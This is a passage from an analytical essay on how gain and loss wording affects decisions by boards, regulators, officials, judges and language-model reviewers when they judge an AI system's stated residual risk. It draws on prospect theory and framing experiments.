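Risky-choice framing has a larger and better established effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's original disease-problem experiment (1981), 72% of participants chose the certain option over the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% did when they were described as deaths.

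Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, whatever they treat as the normal or starting position. Each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before, so losing 600 lives feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400. Losses also weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. In their 1992 version of the theory, a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The figures 0.88 and 2.25 are medians of their participants' estimates, so individuals differ.

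The formula gives the right pattern for the disease problem, even with the probabilities taken at face value:

- In the gain version, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93. The certain option wins.
- In the loss version, 400 certain deaths are worth about −439. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −418. The gamble is less bad, so it wins.

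Kühberger finds that estimates of the effect agree surprisingly well. An early meta-analysis put it at d = 0.31, and a 2018 update that corrected for publication bias put it at 0.52. The Many Labs replication project, which included every participating laboratory's results whether or not they were significant, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found almost the same value. By the conversion described earlier, 0.60 corresponds to a change from 36% to 64%.

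Groups may be no less susceptible to wording than individuals. In the experiments published between 1997 and 2003, four estimates of the effect in groups that decided together averaged 0.72, compared with 0.42 for individuals. Four estimates are too few to show whether discussion makes the effect worse, but they don't support the assumption that a board will overcome it through discussion.

An effect of this size need not reverse the majority's choice. Kühberger gives an invented example in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure option under gain wording and 3 of 30 under loss wording, so most people gamble in both groups. On a board that decides by majority vote, the wording would matter most when the directors were already closely divided.

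### Why death rates put people off surgery

If loss wording always made people take risks, patients who read about deaths should prefer the riskier treatment. McNeil and colleagues (1982) found the opposite. They asked people to choose between two treatments for operable lung cancer, using figures that Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, reproduce:

| Deaths per 100 patients | During treatment | By one year | By five years |
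|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| Radiation | 0 | 23 | 78 |

Surgery is riskier at first than the alternative but saves more people in the long run. When people read how many patients survive at each stage, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% when they read how many die.

McNeil and colleagues thought that the risk of dying during the operation stood out more when the results were given as deaths, because the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. By the same reasoning, a board would see cutting the chance of serious failure from 1% to 0.1% as a tenfold improvement, but would see hardly any change if the same cut were described as going from 99% to 99.9% safe.

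Macchi and Zulato's simpler explanation is that many readers misunderstood the numbers. The 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment, and the 66 by five years include all 32. Readers who take each number as a separate group of deaths will get totals of 108 for surgery and 101 for radiation. These totals are impossible for 100 patients, and they make surgery look worse over five years when it is actually better. This mistake is unlikely with the survival figures, because the 68 people alive after one year are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

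Their first study repeated the original problem with 150 students and found an even bigger effect: 81% chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 20% after reading the death figures. Several students remarked that the deaths added up to more than 100. In the second study, some of the 180 participants read a clearer version with 10 deaths during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. With this version, 73% preferred surgery under the survival wording and 71% under the mortality wording, compared with 64% and 22% with the original numbers.

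A third study tested only the mortality wording, on 430 people. Only 17% of those who saw the original numbers chose surgery, compared with 69% of those who saw the clearer ones. Just over half of the people who saw the original numbers said the numbers must be wrong, compared with about one in nine of those who saw the clearer ones. Among the people who chose radiation after reading the original numbers, 45% said they did so for its long-term benefit, though it has no long-term benefit over surgery.

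So a good part of this well-known framing effect seems to have been a problem of arithmetic, though it is less certain that all of it was. In the second study, only 45 people read each wording of the clearer version, so the difference of two percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The study could have missed an effect as large as the 17 points that McNeil and colleagues originally found. Macchi and Zulato also describe their explanation as one possible interpretation, because people may decide for one reason and report another. The relative risk of 1.51 for surgery may also be too high, to the extent that the experiments behind it used cumulative deaths.

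The lung cancer problem also differs in structure from the disease problem. Both treatments carry a risk of death, so patients are not choosing between a sure thing and a gamble. Mortality wording draws attention to a flaw that surgery has and radiation lacks, the 10 deaths on the operating table. In this respect it works like "25% fat", so it should make surgery less attractive. A memo that describes only the deployment option in terms of failure would draw attention to the flaw in deployment in the same way.

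### A board's choice between delay and deployment

Suppose delaying a model would certainly cost a company 10 units in lost revenue and extra testing, while deploying it now carries a 0.1% chance of a serious failure that costs 10,000 units. The expected loss from deployment is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, the same as the cost of delay, so a board that cared only about expected losses would be indifferent.

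The memo describes both options as losses. Under the 1992 version of prospect theory, delay has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17. A loss of 10,000 has a value of −2.25 × 10,000^0.88, or about −7,450. If the directors take the 0.1% at face value, they multiply this by 0.001 and get about −7. Deployment is then the better option, as the disease problem suggests.

But prospect theory also says that people do not take small probabilities at face value. They give them too much weight in decisions, which helps to explain why people buy insurance against unlikely disasters. In the 1992 version, the weight given to a loss with probability p is

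w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

For p = 0.001, this gives a weight of about 0.0084, more than eight times the real probability. Deployment is now worth 0.0084 × −7,450, or about −63, much worse than delay at −17. In the disease problem, however, the same formula makes the gamble look even better, because it reduces the two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to a weight of about 0.56.

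A board that took the 0.1% probability at face value would accept a certain loss of only about 4 units to avoid the risk, while one that overweighted it as the formula predicts would accept about 44. Delay becomes the better option once the directors give the 0.1% a weight of more than about 0.23%, slightly more than twice its actual value. The 2.25 weighting of losses doesn't affect this threshold because it applies to both options, so the threshold would be the same if the true figure were nearer 1.96, the average in a later meta-analysis that Kühberger cites.

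The same choice can be worded as a gain. If the directors take losing 10,000 units as the reference point, delay preserves 9,990 units for certain, and deployment offers a 99.9% chance of preserving all 10,000. For gains, the 1992 estimate replaces the exponent 0.69 in the weighting formula with 0.61, and the 99.9% receives a weight of only about 0.977. All four combinations of wording and weighting can then be compared:

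| Wording of the options | Treatment of the probability | Value of delay | Value of deployment | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Face value | −17.1 | −7.5 | Deployment |
| Losses | Weighted | −17.1 | −62.7 | Delay |
| Gains | Face value | 3,308.4 | 3,308.0 | Delay, by very little |
| Gains | Weighted | 3,308.4 | 3,233.8 | Delay |

If the board takes the probability at face value, it delays under gain wording and deploys under loss wording, which is the familiar pattern. If it weights the probability, it delays under both wordings. The theory that explains why loss wording leads people to gamble in the disease problem therefore does not predict gambling when the loss is very unlikely.

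There are good reasons to doubt the −63. The weighting implies that people will avoid risk under loss wording when the probability is low, but Kühberger reports that a 1999 meta-analysis looked for this reversal of the usual framing effect and did not find it. Huizenga and colleagues (2023) had a similar result. Kühberger also describes a large experiment by DeKay and colleagues (2022) in which the usual effect held up well across 13 probabilities and many other variations of the disease problem, averaging about 26 percentage points. On this evidence, loss wording might still encourage a board to deploy. However, most experiments use probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, so even the "low" ones may have been far above one in 1,000.

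Directors might also treat 0.1% as zero rather than overweight it. Deployment would then appear to carry no risk, and they would choose it whatever the wording. But it seems easier to round 99.9% up to certainty than to ignore an explicit mention of serious failure, so the positive frame could also increase acceptance in this way. This is a guess about how people read, and an experiment on directors could test it.

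In an ordinary approval memo, a negative frame probably makes the board somewhat less likely to deploy. This prediction is weaker if the memo also presents delay as a certain loss, for example by leading with the customers the company will lose in the next three months. The directors would then have a reason to gamble as well as a reason to hold back, and the existing experiments don't show which would be stronger.

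## Are officials, experts and directors less affected?

Wording affects civil servants and members of parliament about as strongly as it affects the general public. Judges seem to respond less, though still noticeably. A weaker effect on directors and regulators seemed possible because they decide about risks to others as part of their job, usually with training and staff to help them, while most people in the experiments described so far were judging products or treatments for themselves.

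None of these experiments tested a company board or a safety regulator reading a safety case. Most also used gambles like the disease problem. They are good evidence that professionals are susceptible to wording, but we can't tell from them how much it would change a decision about a 0.1% risk.

### Development officials

*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments. It invited 5,872 professional staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then the UK's foreign aid department, to take a survey, and 2,878 responded. Such officials mostly prepare advice for the ministers and executives who make the final decision, so their role resembles that of the specialists who write or review a safety case.

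The officials answered a version of the disease problem in which a new disease was expected to infect 12,000 people. The certain treatment was described as saving 4,000 people in the gain version and as letting 8,000 die in the loss version, and the gamble again had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of the 1,314 officials who read the gain version, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% of the 1,277 who read the loss version.

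This gap of 43 percentage points is nearly as large as the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment. It stayed between 42 and 45 points when Banuri and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, seniority, location, degree subject and whether the person worked on health. The adjustment leaves out appetite for risk, which they measured only at DfID, but the result also held among DfID staff alone. The analysis checked only whether health specialists gambled more often overall, so it doesn't show whether the wording swayed them less than it swayed their colleagues.

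The two versions are not exactly equivalent, as Banuri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Readers are told that the disease will infect 12,000 people but not that it will kill them, so those who see the gain version could assume that anyone a treatment doesn't save will recover anyway. Banuri and colleagues think this would make the gamble more attractive under gain wording, and so make the gap too small. The ambiguity might also widen the gap, because the certain option, as in the original disease problem, doesn't state what happens to everyone else.

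The officials were also answering an online survey about an imaginary disease, without the colleagues and supporting papers they would have at work.

### Politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the disease problem to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They concluded that politicians are at least as subject to common anomalies of choice as the citizens who elect them.

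The evidence suggests that framing affects politicians about as much as it affects other citizens. According to the study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41% of the 154 politicians chose the gamble under gain wording and 80% under loss wording, a gap of 39 points. Among 1,557 citizens of the same countries, the figures were 36% and 71%, a gap of 35 points. Because the sample of politicians is small, their gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the 4-point difference between the groups is weak evidence that politicians are more affected. The politicians were somewhat more willing to gamble overall.

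The gap was 42 points in Belgium, 45 in Canada and 16 in Israel. Only 29 Israeli politicians took part, too few to conclude that they are harder to sway. Sheffer and Loewen (2019) found in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* that gain and loss wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

### Judges

Judges may be a better comparison for regulators because they review other people's decisions. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) reports eight experiments run at training conferences for judges. Two of the experiments copied the structure of the disease problem.

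In one study, 213 judges imagined a lawsuit against a company that had made a vaccine for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. The company had chosen a design that would save 200 of them for certain instead of one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. The judges were asked which design was appropriate. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 91% picked the certain option, compared with 74% when they were described as deaths.

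In the other experiment, 113 bankruptcy judges chose between two plans for a failing business that would otherwise leave its unsecured creditors $600,000 short. One plan would definitely repay $200,000, and the other had a one-third chance of repaying everything. The certain plan was preferred by 92% when the outcomes were described as gains and by 73% when they were described as losses.

The table shows the share of people in each of these groups who chose the gamble, counting only those who answered the question.

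| Who took part | Number | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development officials (Banuri and colleagues) | 2,591 | 22% | 65% | 43 |
| Politicians (Sheffer and colleagues) | 154 | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| Citizens (Sheffer and colleagues) | 1,557 | 36% | 71% | 35 |
| Judges, vaccine case (Rachlinski and Wistrich) | 201 | 9% | 26% | 17 |
| Bankruptcy judges (Rachlinski and Wistrich) | 109 | 8% | 27% | 19 |

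The judges' gaps are less than half as large as those of the officials and politicians. In an earlier experiment on advice about settling a lawsuit, Rachlinski, Wistrich and a colleague also found a smaller effect in judges than in other people who considered similar problems.

Legal training might explain the judges' answers, but so might the questions. Few judges chose the gamble under either wording, perhaps because a court would rarely fault a company for choosing the safer design. No members of the public answered the vaccine or bankruptcy questions for comparison.

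### From gambles to a single figure

All the results in the table concern risky-choice framing. Presenting a residual-risk figure is attribute framing, which usually has a smaller effect and may push the decision the other way. The 43-point gap therefore does not justify predicting that a negative frame would move 43% of directors, or even that it would move them towards deployment.

A few results come closer to the board's situation. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an earlier experiment on 38 administrative law judges in New York City, who are somewhat like regulators because they decide cases within government agencies. Each judge read one of two descriptions of the same system for paying rent and considered whether it was fair. When the system was described as adding $50 for using a credit card, 47% called it unfair, but only 5% did when it was described as taking $50 off for paying in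 cash. Only about 19 judges read each version, though, so the percentages represent roughly nine judges and one judge.

The lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues is another hint that wording affects experts too. Doctors as well as patients favored surgery more when they read about survival instead of death.

In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) repeated an older experiment in which participants chose between two economic policies, one with higher inflation but more jobs. Some participants read that unemployment would be 5% under that policy and 10% under the other, while others read that employment would be 95% or 90%. Halving unemployment sounds like a bigger improvement than raising employment from 90% to 95%. The choice resembles one between a model with a 0.1% chance of failure and one with a 1% chance.

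In the original 1988 experiment, 64% of participants chose the policy with more jobs when they read the unemployment rates, and 46% did when they read the employment rates. In the repeat, with 127 students and professionals, the figures were 53% and 44%. This nine-point difference has a margin of error of at least 17 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the original 18 points.

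### What might protect a board?

Training does not seem to protect people reliably from the effects of wording. Kuehnhanss and colleagues also gave their participants three gambles about economic policy, and compared the 59 people who had at least five years of university study and some work experience with the 68 who did not. The wording shifted the better-qualified group's choices more than the others' on a question about bailing out a European Union country (52 points against 28), but less on a question about jobs (11 points against 39).

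These groups are too small for much confidence in any single comparison. Only eight people, about 6% of the sample, were public officials. Kuehnhanss and colleagues also cite a 1998 meta-analysis suggesting that experts may be somewhat less susceptible to framing than students.

Training may help more when a question has a right answer. Banuri and colleagues showed their officials a table of results and asked which of two conclusions it supported. Officials with economics degrees answered correctly more often than the others. Respondents overall did worse when the table was about the minimum wage (45% correct) than when the same numbers were about a skin cream (65%), and they made more mistakes when the correct answer went against their views on inequality.

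Discussing the questions made officials more accurate but did not reduce the framing effect. At a staff retreat, 81 DfID economists answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Their accuracy on the table question improved by 12% when they worked in pairs. *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases*, the World Bank's 2018 summary of the research, reports that discussion also removed their tendency to keep funding a failing project because of the money already spent. But loss wording raised the share choosing the gamble by 17 percentage points when the economists answered alone, and by slightly more when they answered in pairs.

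Banuri and colleagues suggest that this is because the disease problem has no right answer. Someone who has read a table correctly can show a partner the mistake, but someone who prefers the certain treatment can't prove that the gamble is wrong. A board deciding whether a 0.1% risk is acceptable is in much the same position.

However, the pairs experiment is weak evidence that discussion fails to reduce the effect of wording. It had only 39 pairs, about 20 for each wording, which gives a margin of error of around 31 points, so discussion could have halved the effect without the researchers noticing. Both members of each pair had also read the same version of the problem, so neither could tell the other how it sounded in different words. The same would be true of directors who had all read the same memo.

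Studies of accountability have had mixed results. In the study of Belgian, Canadian and Israeli politicians, 54% chose the gamble in a version that emphasized accountability and 60% in a version that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sheffer and Loewen found that reminding US local politicians of public scrutiny and possible electoral consequences made them take more risk, but only if they wanted to run again.

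These results are about how much risk politicians take, and people can become more cautious or more daring without becoming less sensitive to wording. Accountability might also affect safety regulators differently, because they are likely to get more blame for an accident than credit for a useful product.

Repeated practice may not help much either. Bankruptcy judges regularly decide whether to close a failing business now or let it continue in the hope of recovering more, yet wording affected them about as much as it affected the judges in the vaccine case. Practice helps most when people find out whether they were right, and a board approving low-risk models would rarely find out. If each of ten models has an independent 0.1% chance of serious failure in its first year, the chance that none fails is 0.999^10, or about 99%. If the risk were 1%, the chance would still be 0.99^10, or about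 90%, so seeing no failures would be very weak evidence that the directors had judged the risk well.

Having time to read more might be a better safeguard. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave 198 students four risky choices, each with up to four cards of further information they could open before deciding. Decisions made after opening at most one card showed a 19-point gap between the gain and loss scenarios, but there was no clear gap when students had opened more.

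But the students chose how many cards to open, so the careful readers may have been less susceptible from the start. The gain and loss scenarios also covered different topics, and most of the extra information counted against the gamble.

### Safety standards and the people who apply them

In *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues doubt that the detailed standards engineers follow when assessing safety are enough, though such standards might make wording less important. They examine ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Developers rate each hazard by how often it arises, how well a person could avoid an accident and how severe the harm would be. The rating determines which safety measures they must take.

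However, the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and what counts as unreasonable depends on a judgment about what society would accept. Johnsen and colleagues argue that such standards contain detailed guidance on avoiding unreasonable risks but little on avoiding unreasonable judgments of risk. They base this on general research into human judgment and did not test any safety engineers, so the weakness they identify is possible but unmeasured.

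One of their suggestions is to collect assessors' judgments independently, before the assessors can influence one another, so that individual errors cancel out. This works for random errors but not for a framing effect, because everyone who reads the same sentence may be pushed in the same direction. Suppose assessor i gives a rating of

x_i = r + b + e_i,

where r is the rating the assessor would give on average under neutral wording, b is the shift caused by the frame, and e_i is a random error. Averaging nine independent ratings cuts the typical size of the random error to a third. The shift b stays exactly the same, so the assessors could agree closely and all be too reassured.

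Johnsen and colleagues also want developers to state each residual risk openly, justify it and plan how to keep reducing it. A board would then have the justification and the plan to examine as well as the risk figure, though this would not remove the framing effect.

### Language models as reviewers

A board or regulator may also use an AI language model to summarize or check a safety case, and the model's advice can depend on the wording too. The experiment closest to a residual-risk statement tested models, not people. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to answer yes, no or uncertain to 240 decisions, such as whether to have a medical treatment or make an investment. They stated the same probability either as the chance of success or as the chance of not succeeding.

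The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. In about 92% of the changes, the model was more cautious under the negative frame, moving from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. A shift like that could lead a safety reviewer to ask for more evidence instead of recommending approval.

The effect may be smaller for a residual risk of 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues also had the models rate how risky each action was on a scale from 1 to 5. The negative frame raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%, the highest they tested. If this trend continued up to 99.9%, the effect would be very small.

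In a smaller test with three of the models, stating both probabilities together reduced the share of answers that changed with the wording from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when a model answered an identical question twice. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced it only to 22.8%. A model could still give the same bad recommendation under both wordings, so more consistent advice is not necessarily better.

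Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles for money. Whether the choices were worded as gains or losses made little difference to reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step. Conversational models, which mostly answer directly, were highly sensitive to the wording, more so than the 360 people who faced the same choices. Chandramouli and Gernand likewise found gaps of 27 to 79 points in six models that answered without a reasoning step. Further information narrowed most of these gaps but widened one.

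Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to wording, yet its advice changed with the wording in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can calculate which of two money gambles pays more on average, but it can't calculate whether someone should accept a treatment with a 60% chance of success unless it knows how much that person values each outcome. The DfID economists showed a similar pattern when they corrected each other's reading of a table but not their response to the disease problem.

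Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so an organization would need to test whichever model it uses. This is easier than testing a director, because a reviewer can give a model the same safety case in two separate conversations, once with each frame, and compare the answers. A director who has read one version will remember it when reading the other.

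## Is it a mistake to respond to the frame?

Responding to the frame can be sensible when the writer chose the words candidly. It is usually a mistake when the writer wants approval and would have chosen the same words anyway. Many psychologists have treated any response to the frame as an error, and their argument is short:

1. "99.9% safe" and "a 0.1% chance of serious failure" state the same probability.
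2. A good decision depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
3. So a board that would approve a model after reading one sentence should also approve it after reading the other.

The argument from description invariance appeals to researchers because it lets them find bad decisions without knowing which decision was right. If people accept an operation under one wording and refuse it under an equivalent one, at least one of those choices must be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from framing effects that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

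Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people who saw their two conflicting answers side by side wanted to be consistent. But McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) say in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that the only evidence they offered was anecdotal. In two experiments by Frisch (1993), 31% and 53% of the people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently did not think the versions should be treated the same. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick", and included a pie chart to make clear that the results were identical. Just over half thought that being influenced was in the patient's interest, and reading arguments for and against made no significant difference.

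These answers suggest that many people think a doctor's wording conveys something the number leaves out. They don't refute the argument, because a majority can be wrong about logic.

### Do the two sentences state the same probability?

In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome for 600 people if readers take the figures as exact. But in ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that many. Someone who says they have $20 for a taxi isn't lying if they have $25. As the research blog Data Colada explains, if readers interpret both figures this way, the certain programme is better in the first description than in the second, so it makes sense to choose it only in the first.

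The psychologist David Mandel tested this in 2014. *When Half Is at Least 50%* (Mandel and Kelly, 2024) reports that most participants read the number in the certain option as "at least" that number. The wording affected the choices of those participants, but not of those who read the number as exact.

Mandel and Kelly then ran three more experiments. In the first, 902 people read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 civilians in a war zone. It said that half were likely to survive, unlikely to survive, likely to die or unlikely to die. Participants then estimated the exact number. If they took "half" to mean exactly 500, the survival and death wordings should have produced the same estimates. Instead, participants in all three experiments answered as if "half" meant "at least half". With "likely", they expected more survivors when the forecast was about survival than when it was about death,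 and with "unlikely" they expected fewer. In two of the experiments, people who answered this way tended to be better with numbers, so this seems to be a normal way of understanding language rather than a slip.

On this reading, "99.9% safe" means that the chance of serious failure is 0.1% or lower, while "a 0.1% chance of serious failure" means that it is 0.1% or higher. The first range stops at zero, but the second can extend far above 0.1%. Suppose one director hears the first wording and estimates the risk at 0.05%, the midpoint of 0 and 0.1%. Another hears the second wording, imagines a range from 0.1% to 1%, and estimates 0.55%. Under the expected utility rule described earlier, the first should deploy if a serious failure is less than 1,999 times as bad as a year without one is good, and the second only if it is less than about 181 times as bad. Between those thresholds, they disagree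 even though both apply the rule correctly, because they understood the risk differently.

Nobody seems to have tested the "at least" reading on a figure like 99.9%, and the decimal point may make people take the figure as exact. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that this reading explains framing effects in general, since similar effects occur with gambles for money, where it is implausible. Mandel removed the ambiguity by writing "exactly 200 people". A developer could not honestly say that a risk is exactly 0.1%, but it could say "at most 0.1%" if the evidence supported that.

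### What the choice of words reveals

Even if every director takes the figure as exact, the argument has a gap, because the directors learn both the probability and that the writer chose "99.9% safe" over other wordings. If writers choose their words partly according to what they know or believe, that choice is evidence about those beliefs. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two frames information equivalent only if a reader can draw no relevant conclusion from the choice between them.

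Let C be some fact that matters to the decision, such as that 0.1% is low for this kind of model. If writers use the positive frame more often when C is true, so that

P(positive frame | C) > P(positive frame | not C),

then it follows from Bayes' theorem that

P(C | positive frame) > P(C | negative frame).

A rational reader should therefore be more confident of C after "99.9% safe" than after "a 0.1% chance of serious failure".

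Speakers do seem to choose frames this way. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. The die had either one black side or five. When black came up three times, 83% of people whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever color had come up more often than they expected. McKenzie and Nelson found something similar in 2003 with glasses of water and medical treatments, and listeners in their study correctly guessed the speaker's reference point from the wording.

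The choice of frame can also reveal the speaker's attitude. Sher and McKenzie described a research team as either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate in both versions, and asked people to report the team's record to a manager. People were more likely to report the team's successes when it was described as brilliant.

A 2017 study by Leong and colleagues, described by McKenzie and colleagues, shows that such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. Some participants read that a basketball player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, then guessed how well a typical player does. Other participants saw one of those guesses and the player's full record, with both percentages. This second group valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made", even though they had not seen that frame.

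In a second experiment, people who knew more about basketball were much less affected by the wording, but only when the question was about basketball. They presumably knew how often players score and didn't need to infer it from the wording. Experienced regulators might be less affected too if they knew how often comparable AI systems fail, but with a new kind of model even they might have to rely on hints in the wording.

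Doctors give hints like this too, according to the psychologist Gigerenzer in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?* (2014). A patient who hears that 90% of people are alive five years after an operation still doesn't know how many survive without it, but the doctor's choice to mention survival suggests that the operation is the better option. In experiments with hypothetical scenarios, 80–94% of participants used the survival frame when the alternative led to lower survival, and fewer did when the alternative was better. A patient who treats the wording as an unspoken recommendation is therefore responding intelligently.

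The argument that responding to the frame is a mistake counts only the probability the doctor states, but the patient also needs one the doctor has left out. A patient who responds to the frame can therefore still be deciding purely on outcomes and probabilities. A board that reads "99.9% safe" without any figure for earlier or competing models is in a similar position.

This defense applies to judgments of a single thing. For choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has established that the wording carries relevant information. Both options usually get the same frame, so it is hard to see how "saved" would suggest that one is better than the other. A board that gambled because a memo described both delay and deployment as losses could not easily use this defense.

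### When there is no single right answer

The argument also depends on the board having one best option, and McKenzie and colleagues object that people's values are often too imprecise for that. Suppose the directors can say only that a serious failure would be between 500 and 2,000 times as bad as a year without one is good. At a risk of 0.1%, deploying is better only if the number is below 999, which lies inside their range, so either decision fits their values. At a risk of 1%, the limit falls to 99 and they should refuse. At 0.01%, it rises to 9,999 and they should deploy. Changing their decision between frames would show a mistake at 1% or 0.01%, but not at 0.1%.

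That may do little to reassure the people who bear the risk. If the board's values don't determine the decision, whoever chooses the wording, normally the developer, can settle it.

A regulator also has to treat similar companies alike. Approving one model and refusing another with the same risk because their developers described the risk differently would be unfair, even if each decision were defensible by itself. McKenzie and colleagues accept that two choices can cause trouble together even if neither does alone, but they doubt that this happens much outside the laboratory. It seems that it could happen in licensing.

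### A developer that wants approval

Gigerenzer's doctor is trying to help the patient, whereas a developer has a commercial interest in getting approval, and so has a reason to write "99.9% safe" whatever it believes. People seem to know which wording helps them. In unpublished experiments, Sher and McKenzie gave participants the full details of the disease problem and told them to persuade a listener to choose one of the programmes. Participants were more likely to describe the programmes in terms of lives saved when they were arguing for the programme with the certain outcome.

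Suppose 100 developers each report a 0.1% chance of serious failure. Fifty are confident in their evidence, and each of their models actually has a 0.05% chance. The other fifty have private doubts, and each of their models has a 0.15% chance.

If developers chose their words candidly, perhaps 90% of the confident ones and 30% of the doubtful ones would use the positive frame. Then 45 confident and 15 doubtful developers would use it, so a regulator who reads "99.9% safe" should be 75% sure that the developer is confident. The regulator's best estimate of the risk is then 0.75 × 0.05% + 0.25 × 0.15% = 0.075%. Of the 40 developers who use the negative frame, only 5 are confident, so the same calculation gives a risk of about 0.14%.

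Now suppose all 100 want approval and write "99.9% safe". The regulator learns nothing from the frame and should stay at 0.1%.

| How developers choose their words | What the regulator reads | Chance that the developer is confident | Best estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidly | "99.9% safe" | 75% | 0.075% |
| Candidly | "a 0.1% chance of serious failure" | 12.5% | 0.14% |
| To win approval | "99.9% safe" | 50% | 0.1% |

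A regulator who trusted these developers as a patient trusts a doctor would put the risk at 0.075%, which is 25% too low. If the developers were candid, it would be a mistake to ignore the frame. The figures are invented, but responding to the frame is a mistake whenever confident and doubtful developers are equally likely to use the positive one.

There is some evidence that people make this adjustment. In six experiments with 1,211 participants, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025, *From preference shifts to information leaks*) found that the framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener had competing interests, but only sometimes when the speaker had less freedom to choose the frame.

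In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) had 73 pairs of students play a game in which a messenger chose a frame and a guesser tried to infer the reference point behind it. In the first 16 rounds, both scored when the guesser was right. Messengers chose informative frames, and guessers drew useful conclusions from them. In the next 16 rounds, the messenger scored only when the guesser was wrong. Messengers then stopped choosing frames according to the reference point, and guessers stopped responding to the frames in any systematic way.

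People were less flexible when they only read about a situation. In *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020), telling participants that a computer had picked the frame at random did not reduce the framing effect at all. A randomly chosen frame conveys no information, so at least some of the response looks like habit. A regulator with a single safety case may be more like these readers than like the students, who saw feedback as they played and knew that the other player gained from their errors.

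People can notice what a sentence implies without accepting it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math", which can imply that boys set the standard. Readers who were better at detecting such implications were generally more swayed by them. But readers who named these sentences as an influence on their judgment were swayed less, when there was a stereotype to reject. Stereotypes are a very different subject from residual risk, but a regulator who knows that the developer wants approval has a comparable reason to discount the developer's wording.

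### Could reputation or penalties restore the information?

Developers and regulators deal with each other repeatedly, so a developer that wrote "99.9% safe" about models it doubted might lose credibility when they failed. It might therefore save the positive frame for models it trusted. But repetition alone doesn't guarantee this, since frames carried no information in the students' 16 competitive rounds. The regulator also has to find out later whether the developer's confidence was justified, which it could seldom do from failures this rare. In the example above, 1,000 models from confident developers would produce about 0.5 serious failures, and 1,000 from doubtful developers would produce about 1.5.

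A penalty could work sooner if the regulator could read the developer's internal documents and find the doubts in them. Suppose the positive frame raises the chance of approval by two percentage points, and approval is worth $500 million. The frame is then worth $10 million to the developer. If the regulator would uncover hidden doubts one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million, fifty times the maximum fine under California's SB 53, to deter a developer with doubts from using the frame.

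A bigger difficulty is that the developer has not lied. If it honestly estimates the risk at 0.1%, "99.9% safe" is as accurate as the negative frame, provided "safe" is used in its strict sense. The regulator could punish the choice of words only if it first gave them an additional official meaning, such as that the developer has no serious doubts about its evidence. It would be simpler to require the developer to state its doubts.

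### What a two-frame format would remove

A two-frame format would prevent writers from hinting at the risk through their choice of frame. If developers are candid, this would remove a useful signal, because the regulator in the example could no longer tell the 0.075% group from the 0.14% group and would have to assign 0.1% to everyone. The format might also reduce bias, meaning any reaction to the pleasant or unpleasant words beyond what they reveal about the writer. If every developer writes "99.9% safe" to win approval, the choice of frame carries no signal, so any reduction in bias would come without a loss of information.

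Gigerenzer regards giving both frames as a way to keep the message neutral, but a developer might still be able to hint at its view of the risk by choosing which frame comes first. A regulator might also take a developer's use of both frames as a sign of candor if it was voluntary, but it would reveal nothing about the developer if the law required it.

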